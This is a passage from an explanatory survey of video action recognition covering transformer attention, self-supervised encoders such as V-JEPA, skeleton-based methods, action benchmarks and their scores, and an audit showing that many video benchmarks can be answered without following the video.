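In joint space-time attention, every patch attends to every patch in the clip. Sixteen frames contain 16 × 196 = 3,136 patches, which makes 3,136² = 9,834,496 pairs, or about 9.8 million. Divided attention splits this into two steps. A patch first attends to the 16 patches at its own position in all the frames, and then to the 196 patches in its own frame. That is 3,136 × (16 + 196) = 664,832 pairs, or about 0.66 million, roughly a fifteenth as many. (Both counts leave out one extra token that the model uses for classification.)

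The gap widens with longer clips. At 32 frames, joint attention needs 39.3 million pairs and divided attention needs 1.4 million. Joint attention ran out of memory at that length in Bertasius and colleagues' tests, while a version of TimeSformer with divided attention could process 96 frames.

The price is that a patch can no longer attend directly to a different position in a different frame. If a ball crosses the picture, information about where it was has to travel in two steps: first through time at the old position, then across the current frame to the new one. This didn't lower accuracy in the tests that Bertasius and colleagues ran with 8-frame clips:

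| Attention | Something-Something v2 | Kinetics-400 | Parameters (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divided space-time | 59.5% | 78.0% | 121.4 |
| Joint space-time | 58.5% | 77.4% | 85.9 |
| Within each frame only | 36.6% | 76.9% | 85.9 |

Divided attention's small lead may be due to its extra parameters. Attention between frames adds more than 20 points on Something-Something v2 and about 1 point on Kinetics. Exchanging information between frames has a similar effect in convolutional networks.

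Like averaging, attention doesn't register order by itself. A transformer gets the order of the frames only from the position numbers added in step 2. When Bertasius and colleagues kept the numbers for place in the frame but removed those for time, accuracy on Something-Something v2, a test of motion, fell from 59.5% to 52.5%. The model could no longer distinguish forwards from backwards, but it still got more than half the answers right from the contents of the frames and the differences between them.

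Transformers also need more training data than convolutional networks, because they have fewer built-in assumptions about images. Without ImageNet pretraining, TimeSformer's accuracy on Kinetics was only 64.8%. On Something-Something v2, it beat I3D and SlowFast only when trained on at least three quarters of the training videos.

### Filling in hidden parts of a video

Labelled clips are expensive, and the experiments on static bias showed that a model can often predict the labels by recognising scenery. Masked training needs no labels. It hides part of a video and trains the model to fill in the missing part, using the original video as the correct answer.

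VideoMAE, a transformer trained this way, reconstructs the missing pixels. Kuhn and colleagues explain that this is too easy if the hidden patches are scattered at random, because little changes between frames and the model can often copy a hidden patch from the next frame. VideoMAE therefore hides the same positions in every frame, a pattern called tube masking, and can hide 90% to 95% of the clip.

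Reconstructing pixels takes effort that may not help with recognition. To be right about a windy tree, a model would have to predict the position of each leaf. *OmniRAS* (2026), a study of video encoders for robot-assisted surgery, gives the examples of smoke and of reflections on wet tissue. V-JEPA predicts features of the hidden part instead of its pixels, and the features can leave out such details. Bardes and colleagues train it to

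minimise over θ and φ: ‖ P_φ(E_θ(x), Δ_y) − sg(Ē_θ(y)) ‖₁

The symbols mean the following:

- x is the visible part of the clip, and y is the hidden part.
- E_θ is the encoder, with weights θ. It receives only x.
- Δ_y gives the positions of the hidden patches in space and time.
- P_φ is the predictor, a smaller transformer with weights φ. It predicts the features at those positions from the features of x.
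- Ē_θ is the target encoder, a slowly updated copy of E_θ. It processes the whole clip, and its features at the hidden positions are the correct answers.
- sg means "stop gradient": training doesn't adjust the target encoder to make the answers easier to predict.
- ‖ · ‖₁ is the sum of the absolute differences. If the prediction is (0.2, 0.7) and the target is (0.5, 0.6), the loss is 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4.

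The target encoder's weights are a moving average of the encoder's. After each training step, every averaged weight θ̄ becomes mθ̄ + (1 − m)θ, where θ is the encoder's current value for that weight and m is slightly below 1. With m = 0.99, for example, an averaged weight of 2 moves to 2.01 if the encoder's weight is 3.

The slow copy and the stop-gradient are meant to prevent collapse. If a single encoder produced both the input features and the targets, it could reduce the loss to zero by giving the same output for every video. Bardes and colleagues offer a theoretical reason why their method avoids this. If the predictor is always close to the best possible one, the encoder can lower the loss only by capturing more information about the clip. They hypothesise, but do not prove, that the predictor stays this close because the targets change slowly.

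Targets that change during training also make the loss hard to interpret. *OmniRAS* points out that the loss can fall because the features have changed, even if they are no more useful. Researchers therefore have to check progress with a separate task, such as classifying actions.

### Why this should teach motion

V-JEPA's masks hide large blocks at the same positions in every frame, covering about 90% of the clip on average. Suppose a ball rolls into a hidden block from the left. To predict which hidden patch contains the ball four frames later, the model must estimate its speed and direction, which it can do only by comparing the frames where the ball was visible.

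The argument is incomplete because a model can reduce much of the loss without learning about motion. Most of a typical hidden block is wall, floor or sky, which the model can predict from appearance alone. Experiments are needed to measure how much it learns about motion.

Bardes and colleagues trained two otherwise similar encoders, one to predict pixels and the other to predict features. Predicting features raised accuracy from 68.6% to 73.7% on Kinetics-400 and from 73.3% to 74.8% on ImageNet, but only from 66.0% to 66.2% on Something-Something v2. Kuhn and colleagues later trained VideoMAE V2, which predicts pixels, and V-JEPA 2, which predicts features, on the same videos with equal computation. VideoMAE V2 was slightly ahead on Something-Something v2, by 43.6% to 42.5%. The good motion features therefore seem to come from filling in hidden video, whether the model predicts pixels or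 features, while predicting features mostly helps with appearance.

*V-JEPA 2* keeps the same training objective and increases nearly everything else. Starting from a 300-million-parameter encoder, its developers measured the average gain over six motion and appearance tests:

- Going from 2 million to 22 million training videos and images added 1.0 point.
- Enlarging the encoder to 1 billion parameters added 1.5.
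- Training for 252,000 steps instead of 90,000 added 0.8.
- Raising the resolution and using 64 frames instead of 16 brought the total gain to 4.0.

The larger dataset helped most on the appearance tests. Each step also requires more resources, and the full dataset contains more than a million hours of video.

### Video encoders from 2026

In *V-JEPA 2.1*, Mur-Labadia, Muckley and colleagues (2026) changed the training loss to cover visible patches as well as hidden ones, and applied it at several depths of the encoder instead of only at the end. These changes are meant to produce features that describe each location accurately, which helps with tasks such as estimating depth or guiding a robot's grip. Motion recognition hardly changed, with the new encoder scoring 77.7% on Something-Something v2, compared with 77.3% for V-JEPA 2.

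LeVJEPA, by Kuhn and colleagues, removes the target encoder, the stop-gradient and the predictor. One encoder processes a clip and several smaller crops of it, and training makes their features more similar. To prevent collapse, a second term in the loss requires the features of a batch of clips to follow a bell-shaped distribution in every direction, which identical outputs can't do. LeVJEPA also discards a random 95% of the patches before encoding. Trained on the same data for the same number of passes, it roughly matched or beat V-JEPA 2 on ImageNet using a fifth to a twentieth of the computation.

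LeVJEPA is weaker at recognising motion than still images. With equal computation, it beat the best older method by 7.6 points on ImageNet but was 3.2 points behind on Something-Something v2. Discarding more patches steadily improved ImageNet accuracy, but discarding more than 30% reduced accuracy on Something-Something v2 unless training lasted longer. Kuhn and colleagues think this is because a model can't follow a movement when most of the patches along its path are missing.

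LeVJEPA also uses attention to compute each frame's features from only that frame and earlier ones. This restriction didn't reduce accuracy on ImageNet, and it suits live video because the encoder can add each new frame without processing the old ones again.

*Self-Supervised Learning of Structured Dynamics from Videos* (2026) instead leaves an image encoder unchanged and trains separate motion tokens on top of its features. This fits the earlier finding that image features mostly lack a comparison between frames.

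Researchers know much more about how well these encoders score than about how they represent movement. *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable Egocentric State-Change Features in Frozen V-JEPA Representations* (2026) describes the organisation of the encoders' internal features as still poorly understood.

### Reducing people to skeletons

Skeleton-based recognition discards the picture before classifying the action. A pose estimator finds joints such as shoulders, elbows and knees in each frame, and a second model classifies how they move. Sixteen frames with 17 joints and two coordinates per joint come to 544 numbers, compared with about 2.4 million for 16 colour frames of 224 × 224 pixels. A common type of classifier treats the joints as a network of points, linking each joint to its neighbours in the body and to itself in the next frame. Predicting hidden features also works with skeletons.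 *VJEPA* (2026), a paper on a probabilistic relative of V-JEPA, mentions a system called S-JEPA that does this.

A skeleton keeps a person's posture and the speed, direction and order of their movements. It removes scenery and clothing, so a model can't label a clip "swimming" because it shows a pool. This is probably why a pose-based method did best on Weinzaepfel and Rogez's videos of mimed actions, though its accuracy was still low.

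A skeleton also leaves out every object. Drinking from a cup and answering a phone both bring a hand to the head, and Carreira and Zisserman note that only the instrument distinguishes some Kinetics actions, such as playing different wind instruments. Someone pulling a door open may move almost the same way as someone pulling it shut from the other side. Simple skeletons leave out fingers and facial expressions too.

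The classifier also depends entirely on the pose estimator. If a shop counter hides a customer's hands, the estimator either estimates their position without seeing them or leaves them out, and the classifier can't correct for this because it doesn't receive the image.

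## Which benchmarks test action recognition, and where do scores stand?

A benchmark is a fixed set of test videos with known answers, which lets researchers compare models on the same task. Action benchmarks differ a lot in what a model must detect. In some, a broad label that fits the scenery is usually right, while in others the answer depends on which way a hand moved, how many times a diver twisted, or exactly when someone started to pour.

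### Broad labels and fine distinctions

The HMDB51 (2011) and UCF101 (2012) benchmarks cover 51 and 101 actions. Both are small by current standards, and researchers now often use them to test models that have had little or no training on their labels. *Spatio-Temporal Similarity Volume Aggregation for Open-Vocabulary Action Recognition* (2026), for example, presents a model trained on Kinetics-400 that classifies UCF101 and HMDB51 clips without further training. Kinetics-400 consists of YouTube clips about ten seconds long, and later versions extend it to 600 and 700 actions. Its labels are mostly broad, like "long jump", and a model can often guess them from the scenery.

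Something-Something v2 makes it harder to identify an action from the object alone, because its 174 labels replace the object's name with "something". Some of the labels listed in *Latent Video Prediction for World Modeling* (2026) differ only in direction, such as pushing something from left to right or from right to left. Others separate a real action from a fake one, such as throwing something and pretending to throw it, which can look alike until the object leaves the hand or stays in it. The clips last about 2 to 6 seconds, according to *VideoSEMA* (2026).

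Diving-48 covers 48 types of competitive dive, which differ in take-off, number of somersaults and twists, and body position. Every clip shows a pool, so the pool doesn't help distinguish the dives. FineGym (2020) applies the same idea to gymnastics, with labels at several levels, from the apparatus down to the individual element.

### When, where and what comes next

ActivityNet and Charades use longer videos and also record when each action happens. ActivityNet covers broad activities in untrimmed web video. Charades consists of short scripted scenes that people filmed at home. Several actions can overlap in a scene, such as holding a phone while closing a door. AVA also tests location, requiring a model to draw a box around each person in a film scene and label what they are doing.

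EPIC-Kitchens-100 contains about 100 hours of unscripted cooking, filmed from the cook's point of view in 45 kitchens. Each action combines one of 97 verbs with one of 300 nouns, and 3,568 combinations occur. Researchers use the dataset for several tasks, including anticipation, where the model's input stops one second before the action starts. The model in *JFAA* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) receives 32 frames at 8 fps, covering the four seconds before that cut-off.

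Several next actions are often plausible, so the model gets five guesses. For each action, the evaluator works out how often the correct answer is among the five, then averages these recall figures over all actions, so rare actions count as much as common ones. Suppose "cut onion" comes up ten times and is among the model's guesses four times, while "peel garlic" comes up once and is among them. The two recalls are 40% and 100%, so the score is 70%, although the model was right only 5 times out of 11.

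### Current scores

The table gives recent high scores for six benchmarks, including VideoNet, a 2026 test described below. The sizes of Something-Something v2 and Diving-48 come from *Spatio-Temporal Similarity Volume Aggregation* and *Learning from Next-Frame Prediction* (2025). Two of the scores are for InternVideo2, a video model introduced by Wang, Li and colleagues (2024). *VideoNet* (Yadav, Salehi and colleagues, 2026) cites these two scores as evidence that current models have little trouble with broad labels.

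| Benchmark | Size | Clip type | Metric | High score | Model and date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kinetics-400 | about 260,000 training and validation clips, 400 actions | YouTube, about 10 seconds | accuracy | 92.1% | InternVideo2, 2024 |
| ActivityNet | about 20,000 videos, 200 activities | untrimmed web video | accuracy in naming the activity | 95.9% | InternVideo2, 2024 |
| Something-Something v2 | 193,690 training and validation clips, 174 actions | hands and objects, 2–6 seconds | accuracy | 77.7% | V-JEPA 2.1, March 2026 |
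| Diving-48 | about 17,000 clips, 48 dives | single dives | accuracy | 90.2% | V-JEPA 2, 2025 |
| EPIC-Kitchens-100, anticipation | about 90,000 action segments, 3,568 actions | first-person cooking video | average recall with five guesses | 40.8% | V-JEPA 2.1, March 2026 |
| VideoNet | 5,000 clips, 1,000 actions | specialist actions, typically 5 seconds | accuracy with four options | 69.9% | Gemini 3.1 Pro, May 2026 |

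The ActivityNet score is for naming the activity, which is much easier than marking when it starts and ends.

Scores on Kinetics-400 have little room left to improve. I3D's best score in 2017 was 74.2%, *MViTv2* (2021) reports 86.1% for a video transformer, and *UniFormerV2* (2022) presents the first model to reach 90.0%. Scores on Something-Something v2 have risen more slowly, from MViTv2's 73.3% to 77.7% in a little over four years.

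But that comparison understates how much the encoders have improved, because MViTv2's developers trained the whole network on the task, while V-JEPA 2's scores come from a frozen encoder. The difference also matters on Kinetics, where the largest InternVideo2 model scores 88.8% with its encoder frozen.

As with DINOv2, scores for frozen encoders depend on the classifier. The 1-billion-parameter InternVideo2 encoder gets 67.3% on Something-Something v2 with a single-layer classifier, according to *InternVideo-Next* (2025), and 69.7% with a four-layer classifier, according to *V-JEPA 2*. *InternVideo-Next* also reports 73.0% for its own large encoder and 72.0% for the large V-JEPA 2 encoder, but the V-JEPA 2 encoder scored 73.7% in its developers' own test. A difference of a point or two between papers is therefore weak evidence that one model is better.

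### Anticipation scores drop on the hidden test set

The 40.8% in the table follows other quick gains on EPIC-Kitchens-100. V-JEPA 2 scored 32.7% with 300 million parameters and 39.7% with 1 billion and a higher resolution, while the best earlier model in the same comparison scored 27.6%. V-JEPA 2's scores come from the validation set, whose answers are public. Scores are much lower in the organisers' yearly challenge, which uses a test set with hidden answers.

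Chu and colleagues won the 2026 challenge with 27.95%. They left V-JEPA 2.1 unchanged, used its predictor to estimate the features of the near future, and trained a small classifier on these and the features of the observed frames. Their best single checkpoint (a saved state of the classifier during training) had scored 39.6% on the validation set. Using that set to choose between checkpoints can't explain much of the drop to 27.95%, since the ten checkpoints they list all scored between 38.8% and 39.6%. More training data doesn't seem to help. *TAP-JEPA* (Wang and Xu, 2026) used the same encoder, added most of the validation set to the training data, and came second with 27.91%.

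An older model, InAViT, scored 25.8% on the validation set, and a challenge entry under its name scored 23.75% on the hidden test set. The newer approach is about 14 points ahead on validation but only about 4 points ahead on the hidden test. This comparison is rough because the InAViT entry may differ from the published model. I put more weight on the hidden test, where the recent progress in anticipation looks much smaller.

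Some of the remaining errors come from ambiguous footage. Wang and Xu's model, for example, predicted "take onion" when the cook was about to cut it. Chu and colleagues' model predicted "wash plate" instead of "wash cloth" at a sink where both were visible.

### Do good scores carry over?

Because training and test clips usually come from the same source, a high score may not carry over to other videos. *A Large-scale Study of Spatiotemporal Representation Learning with a New Benchmark on Action Recognition* (Deng, Yang and Chen, 2023) introduced BEAR, a benchmark that combines 18 datasets in five groups: anomalies, gestures, daily life, sports and instructional videos. The study tested six common video models after ordinary training on each dataset, after training on only a few examples, and with training and test videos from different sources. Good results on the usual benchmarks didn't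 guarantee good results on the datasets closest to real applications.

BEAR tested models that predate V-JEPA 2 and the current multimodal language models, so its scores are out of date. The question it examined is still worth studying, and VideoNet examines a version of it with newer models.

### VideoNet: a thousand specialist actions

VideoNet has labels for 1,000 actions across 37 domains, including figure skating, crochet, suturing, break dancing and pen spinning. It has 22 labels for bouldering alone, while ActivityNet has a single label for rock climbing. Yadav and colleagues argue that these are the sorts of actions people would ask a model about, and that recognising them requires attention to small movements. In figure skating, for instance, a flip jump differs from a Salchow in its use of the toe pick.

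Experts in 37 fields would be expensive to hire, so Yadav and colleagues designed a process that mostly does without them:

1. They took lists of actions from expert-written sources, extended them with a language model, and had a language model with web search write a plain definition of each action.
2. One paid annotator per action looked for seven clips of it, each from a different video.
3. Three other annotators judged whether each clip showed the action, and the majority decided. Five or six of the seven usually did, so the annotators mainly had to spot the odd ones out.
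4. Another annotator corrected clips that started or ended at the wrong moment. One of the researchers then went through all 5,000 remaining clips by hand.

Experts checked 620 clips from seven domains and agreed with 605 of the labels (97.6%). Where Yadav and colleagues couldn't find an expert, they trained someone on a large sample of the domain's own data. That is a weaker check, because the person could learn any systematic mistakes in the clips.

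Yadav and colleagues used language models to pick "hard negatives", which are wrong options that look similar to the correct action, such as a put-back dunk for an alley-oop dunk. A free throw would be too easy, because a model could rule it out from where the players are standing. The team also removed wrong options that could plausibly occur in the same clip. Good decoys are hard to find for some actions, such as air-frying, because hardly anything else involves an air fryer.

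### How models and people did

In the main test, the model chooses among four actions from the same domain, so guessing gives about 25%. In a second, yes-or-no test, the model decides whether a clip contains a named action. Half of the correct answers are yes, so guessing gives 50%. The table also gives yes-or-no scores when the model received only the middle frame, and when it first received three example clips of the action. Scores are percentage accuracy.

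| Model | Four options | Yes/no, middle frame only | Yes/no, whole clip | Yes/no, with three examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.9 | 69.4 | 72.0 | 67.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 68.7 | 68.6 | 70.3 | 75.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 68.0 | 66.5 | 72.4 | 76.3 |
| GPT-5 | 67.6 | 66.6 | 72.9 | 75.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 45.0 | 55.8 | 59.3 | 66.2 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 44.1 | 55.2 | 57.4 | 60.5 |

The first four are proprietary models from Google and OpenAI, released between August 2025 and early 2026. The last two are much smaller models that anyone can download, so the gap in scores between the groups reflects size as well as other differences in how the companies build their models. Newer models may score higher than any of these.

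Averages hide large differences between subjects. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 94.1% on food and drink but only 58.6% on dance. Yadav and colleagues suspect that many of the food questions can be answered just by recognising an object.

Models can reach most of their score with only the middle frame. Seeing the rest of the clip added about 6 points for the two GPT models and between 1.7 and 3.4 points for the others. Receiving too few frames explains at most a small part of why the gain is so small. The GPT and Gemini models received 1 fps, which is about five frames for a typical clip and three for a typical clip of pen spinning, but raising the rate to 4 fps only took GPT-5.4 from 72.4% to 74.4%.

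Yadav and colleagues also gave 698 of the yes-or-no questions to people without special expertise, and took the majority answer of three people for each. People scored 69.1% when given a written definition of the action, a little below the proprietary models, and 82.7% when also shown three example clips. Most of the gain came from clips of a different but similar-looking action, where accuracy rose from 51.6% to 71.9%. On clips that did show the action, it rose from 86.5% to 93.4%.

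The models gained only about 3 points on average from the same number of examples, and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 4.8. With three examples, Gemini answered no much more often, so its accuracy rose from 78.9% to 93.3% on clips of a different action but fell from 65.1% to 41.0% on clips that did show the action. Yadav and colleagues suggest that a model may compare irrelevant details, such as the background or camera angle, or that their prompt may have pushed it towards answering no.

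The wording of the prompt matters. For GPT-4o, an older model, a more lenient prompt worked much like a lower detection threshold. It raised accuracy from 67.0% to 87.2% on clips that showed the action and lowered it from 73.2% to 55.2% on clips that did not. Overall accuracy barely changed, from 70.1% to 71.2%.

Models built only for video classification did worse still. ViCLIP, which matches videos with text, has the correct Kinetics label among its top five guesses 98.2% of the time, but its best result on VideoNet's yes-or-no test was 54.6%. The contrast is large even allowing for the harshness of the VideoNet test, in which ViCLIP had to compare features with a few example clips.

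### Is the problem a lack of specialist training data?

Yadav and colleagues think models do badly on VideoNet partly because their training data contains too few specialist actions. To test this, they built a training set without human annotators. They used Gemini 2.5 Flash to find when actions occur in web videos, which it did well even though it was bad at naming them. They took the labels from video titles and speech. Under the strictest rule, they kept a clip only if the title named an action and the video contained just one clip of any action in that domain.

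This rule left about 162,000 clips. Training on them raised the accuracy of Molmo2-4B, a small open model, from 42.0% to 53.5% with four options, and from 55.3% to 66.6% in the yes-or-no test. It then outscored open models twice its size. A looser rule left about 496,000 clips, but training on those gave only 48.2% with four options, so cleaner labels seem to have mattered more than the number of clips.

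These results partly support the explanation. The trained model gained 7.7 points when it received the whole clip instead of the middle frame, more than any other model in that test, so it had probably learned to use some of the movement. However, Yadav and colleagues searched for training videos with the benchmark's own list of actions, and the training questions had the same two formats as the test. The experiment therefore shows that a model can learn these thousand actions from examples, but not that it would do better on a sport or craft that isn't on the list. The model's accuracy on food even fell, from 74.7% to 69.4%.

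Adding written definitions of the actions raised people's accuracy by about 4.5 points but the GPT models' by only 0.5, and it lowered Gemini 3.1 Pro's by 2. Yadav and colleagues conclude that the models know the descriptions but have trouble matching them to what happens in the clip.

Kim, Kim and Choi (2026) report a possible explanation in *V-JEPA-LM*. They connected a frozen V-JEPA 2.1 encoder to a language model, trained the language model on the usual captions and questions, and tested whether it could tell if one copy of a clip ran faster than, slower than or at the same speed as another. Linear classifiers were right 86.7% of the time on the encoder's features and 83.5% of the time on the features passed to the language model. The language model itself was right 33.7% of the time, about chance. The speed information reached the language model, but ordinary captions and questions had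 rarely required it to use it.

Kim and colleagues then added training questions about altered copies of the same video, for example one played forwards and one played backwards, so that the answer depended only on the change. These questions made up about 6% of the training examples, and accuracy on the speed questions rose to 92.8%. The experiment tested one narrow skill in a small model, so the gain may not carry over to telling a flip jump from a Salchow. But it suggests that VideoNet's training set may have helped partly because its questions required attention to movement. It also suggests that developers could get some of the same benefit from everyday videos, without collecting examples of every specialist action.

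## Does a high video score show that a model followed the events?

A high video score often doesn't show that a model followed the events. On VideoNet, models could get most of their score from the middle frame, and many other benchmarks share this weakness. Researchers now mostly test multimodal language models with multiple-choice questions about a video, and the wording of a question or its options can also reveal the answer.

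### Answering without following the video

The problem is older than the current models. In 2022, Buch and colleagues answered many questions from the benchmarks of the time using one selected frame per video. In 2023, Lei and colleagues showed that a single-frame model could beat models that used several frames on popular video-and-language datasets. Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Video-Index*, describe both results as background to a much larger audit, which they published in October 2026. They give an example of each of five shortcuts:

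- **The options.** A question in the benchmark ExAct asks which expert comment fits a basketball shot. The right answer is the only option that says "participant" instead of "player", and the only one that gives no reason for its advice. Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5 picked it without the question or the video.
- **The question.** MMR-V asks for a suitable title for a video. Ten of the eleven options are generic phrases about ratings, technology or work, and the other names the television series *Black Mirror*. Two models picked it without the video.
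- **Other questions.** TimeScope asks what a girl does after getting a cup of coffee, once about an hour-long video and once about a three-minute one, with the same options and answer. A program that copies the answer to the most similar earlier question gets the second one right.
- **Captions.** NExT-QA asks why a blade stopped moving. Captions of separate frames describe a man with a small drone, but never the baby, lady or girl mentioned in three of the wrong options. Claude Opus 5 read the captions and chose the man.
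- **Frames in any order.** MVBench asks what a person will do next. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash answered correctly with the frames in order and again with the frames shuffled.

### An audit of 115 benchmarks

Song and colleagues tried these shortcuts, which they call attacks, on 115 English multiple-choice benchmarks that don't require sound. They sampled about 300 questions from each, or all of them if there were fewer. The attacks form five levels, each of which adds information to the one before. The exploitability of a benchmark at a given level is

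ε = max acc(a) − c

where acc(a) is the accuracy of attack a, the maximum is over all attacks up to that level, and c is the accuracy of guessing. On ExAct, Claude Opus 5 got 240 of 300 questions right from the options alone, which is 80%. Each question has five options, so guessing gives 20%, and ε is 60 percentage points.

A benchmark "breaks" at the first level where the best attack scores within 5 points of a reference model that receives the video. This means ε ≥ s − c − 0.05, where s is the reference model's accuracy. The reference model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, scored 83.7% on ExAct with 32 frames, so the threshold is 0.837 − 0.20 − 0.05 = 0.587. ExAct breaks at the first level, where ε is 0.60.

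| Level | What the attacks can use | Benchmarks that break here |
|---|---|---|
| Options | the answer options | 17 |
| Text | the question as well | 13 |
| Pool | other questions and their answers | 5 |
| Frame | one frame, or captions of 32 frames | 27 |
| Order | 32 shuffled frames, or a continuous tenth of the video | 15 |
| None | – | 38 |

The attacker breaks 35 of the 115 benchmarks before receiving any frame, and 38 remain unbroken at every level. Those 38 were tested only against these attacks, and a stronger model might break some of them.

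A benchmark can break even if its questions aren't easy to guess. If the reference model does little better than guessing, almost any attack will come within 5 points of it. This is the case for many of the option-level breaks, so some of those benchmarks may just be too hard for the reference model.

A benchmark that breaks on captions may still require a model to follow events, though not to perceive motion directly. A separate model wrote each caption from one frame, but Claude Opus 5 received all 32 captions in order and could piece the events together from them. Of the 78 benchmarks with full results at the frame level, captions came within 5 points of the reference on 23, while one frame did so on only 8.

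Repetition is another weakness. In 63 benchmarks, at least half the questions are near-duplicates of others. That count is based on the questions' wording, so it includes benchmarks that ask the same thing about many different videos, which isn't necessarily a fault. But even when Song and colleagues took the videos into account, a sample of 200 questions from the median benchmark contained only about as much variety as 32 fully distinct ones.

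### Newer benchmarks break earlier

Of the benchmarks released up to 2024, 19% break before a model is shown any frame, compared with 34% of those from 2025 and 2026. Almost all of the increase comes from the text and pool levels. Models that read only the question and options break 1 of the 26 older benchmarks and 12 of the 89 newer ones. About 15% of each group breaks on the options alone.

Song and colleagues suggest that the cause is the use of language models to write or refine questions. A language model may produce a question whose answer another language model can guess without the video. This would fit the pattern, but the audit doesn't test it directly. The older group is also so small that two more early breaks would have raised its share from 19% to 27%.

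The audit also examined which skills the reference model lacked when it answered wrongly. Claude Opus 5 sorted the errors into 18 categories, and Song and colleagues kept only the errors on which two independent judgements agreed. Among the 76 benchmarks with enough such errors, fine-grained action was the most common category on 27, followed by spatial relations on 13, and temporal order and action counting on 7 each. The categories were ranked by number of errors, not error rate, so a benchmark with many questions about actions will tend to produce many action errors. Even so, the result fits the low scores on VideoNet.

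### What a shuffling test can show

Shuffling the frames seems like a direct test of whether a model follows events. On the 51 benchmarks that remained after the first four levels, models kept a median of 96% of their full-video accuracy when the frames were shuffled. When they received only a continuous tenth of the video, they kept 78%.

The 96% figure slightly understates the effect of shuffling because it includes answers that a model would get right by guessing. On a test with two options per question, a model whose accuracy falls from 60% to 57.6% keeps 96% of its accuracy but loses about a quarter of its margin over guessing.

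If shuffling a video's frames doesn't change a model's score, the questions may not depend on order. Shuffling shouldn't matter, for example, when a question asks what colour a car is. But the score also won't change if the model ignores order, even on questions that depend on it. If half the doors in a set of clips are opening and the model answers "opening" every time, it scores 50% whether or not the frames are shuffled. A strong model might also work out the original order from the pictures, since a sandwich usually gets smaller as someone eats it.

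Some models seem to miss the order of frames. In *What's the Catch?*, Hradil and Sánchez Villegas (2026) swapped two neighbouring frames in short image sequences and asked five small open models whether the sequence was inconsistent. The best result on any of the four datasets was 57.4%, while guessing would give 50%. People scored between 75.0% and 91.7% on a smaller sample. The best models detected a frame of random noise up to 99.6% of the time, so the models could examine individual frames well enough.

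In Song and colleagues' audit, shuffling lowered the accuracy of Qwen3-VL-8B, one of those five models, from 50% to 37% on TVBench, a test of temporal order. Guessing on TVBench gives about 33%. On EgoSchema, the model's accuracy fell only from 78% to 76%. Since the model evidently uses order to some extent on TVBench, the small drop on EgoSchema probably means that few of the questions there depend on order.

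A drop in score when frames are shuffled isn't conclusive either, because shuffled frames don't look like ordinary video and might confuse a model for other reasons. Minimal pairs avoid much of this problem, since both videos can be natural and the right answer changes with the events.

Of the 18 benchmarks that Song and colleagues class as temporal, 10 withstood every attack, but 6 failed when models were given only the answer options. A benchmark's name or stated purpose is therefore a poor guide to whether it tests understanding of the order of events.

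### EgoSchema and EgoTempo

EgoSchema consists of five-option questions about three-minute videos filmed from the wearer's point of view. In its original evaluation, people scored about 76% and the models below 33% (Zamani and Ziaeetabar, 2026, *Vision-Language Models for Egocentric Video*). Qwen3-VL-8B scored 78%, but it also scored 59% from a single frame, so the higher score does not by itself show human-level understanding of long videos.

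Plizzari, Tonioni and colleagues (2025), in *Omnia de EgoTempo*, built a benchmark that makes this much harder. EgoTempo has 500 questions about first-person videos that last 45 seconds on average. They ask, for example, how many times someone opens the fridge, or what they pick up before rubbing their hands together. Plizzari and colleagues gave a Gemini model different amounts of each video:

| Input | EgoSchema | EgoTempo |
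|---|---|---|
| Question text only | 31.3% | 10.0% |
| One frame | 50.6% | 9.1% |
| One frame every 10 seconds | 69.8% | 19.0% |
| One frame every 2 seconds | 70.4% | 32.7% |
| One frame per second | 70.5% | 39.1% |

On EgoSchema, accuracy hardly improves when models see more than one frame every 10 seconds. On EgoTempo, it doubles again between that rate and one frame per second. Part of the difference comes from video length, because one frame every 10 seconds gives a model 18 frames of a typical EgoSchema video but only four or five of an EgoTempo video.

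Two other differences exaggerate the contrast. EgoSchema is multiple-choice, so a model can score 20% by guessing, while EgoTempo requires a written answer, which is much harder to guess. When Plizzari and colleagues built EgoTempo, they also discarded questions that Gemini could answer from one frame, so a low single-frame score for Gemini was almost guaranteed. The steady improvement with more frames is better evidence that answering the questions requires the video.

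Later researchers have adjusted both benchmarks. *Incentivizing Temporal-Awareness in Egocentric Video Understanding Models* (2026) describes tests on filtered parts of EgoSchema that leave out many of the questions that text or a single frame can answer. It also describes a multiple-choice version of EgoTempo, with wrong options written by Gemini 2.5. The multiple-choice format makes scoring more stable, but the options could contain clues that give away the answers, as they did on ExAct.

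### Scoring groups of questions

Video-MME, a general video benchmark from 2024, became a standard test for models such as Gemini and GPT. Its developers now consider its scores nearly saturated, although people who use the models still find clear weaknesses. The audit found one possible reason. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 80.0% with 32 frames, but a model given only the text still scored 56.7% on the four-option questions, where random guessing would average 25%.

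The replacement, *Video-MME-v2* (2026), has 800 videos with four related questions each. Every question has eight options, which lowers the expected score from guessing to 12.5%. The developers removed questions that Gemini 3 Pro could answer from the text alone, and chose mostly videos published in 2025 or later, which are less likely to be in models' training data.

They also changed the scoring. If a model answers N of the four questions in a group correctly, it gets (N/4)² for the group. Two correct answers earn 0.25 instead of 0.5, and three earn 0.5625 instead of 0.75. In some groups, the questions form a chain of reasoning, and only the correct answers before the first mistake count. A model that answers only the third question wrong gets credit for two answers instead of three.

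Gemini 3 Pro, the best model in the original test, scored 49.4, compared with 90.7 for people. Its ordinary accuracy was 66.1%, compared with 94.9% for people. *Video-MME-v2* presents the lower group score as a sign that models answer related questions inconsistently, but most of the drop follows from the formula. If a model gets each question right with probability p, regardless of how it does on the others, its expected score for a group without a chain is

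p² + p(1 − p)/4

For p = 0.661, this is 0.493, or 49.3 on the benchmark's scale. Gemini 3 Pro's actual score on these groups was 50.8. The new scoring therefore mostly magnifies the differences in accuracy between models, and adds little evidence about whether a model understood a video as a whole.

The other changes seem more useful. In the audit, a model that received only the text scored 29.3% on *Video-MME-v2*, far less than on Video-MME but still more than twice the score for guessing. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 48.0% with 32 frames. Gemini 3 Pro's group score fell from 49.4 to 38.2 without audio, so a score that includes audio partly measures how well a model follows speech.

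### The 840 hardest questions

Song and colleagues used the audit to build a new test, also called Video-Index. They started with 505,518 questions from 112 benchmarks, removed those that simple attacks could solve, and ranked the rest by how well they resisted such attacks. Claude Opus 5 then checked the answers against the frames. The final set has 840 questions from 76 benchmarks, divided equally between perception, time, space and physics, and reasoning and knowledge.

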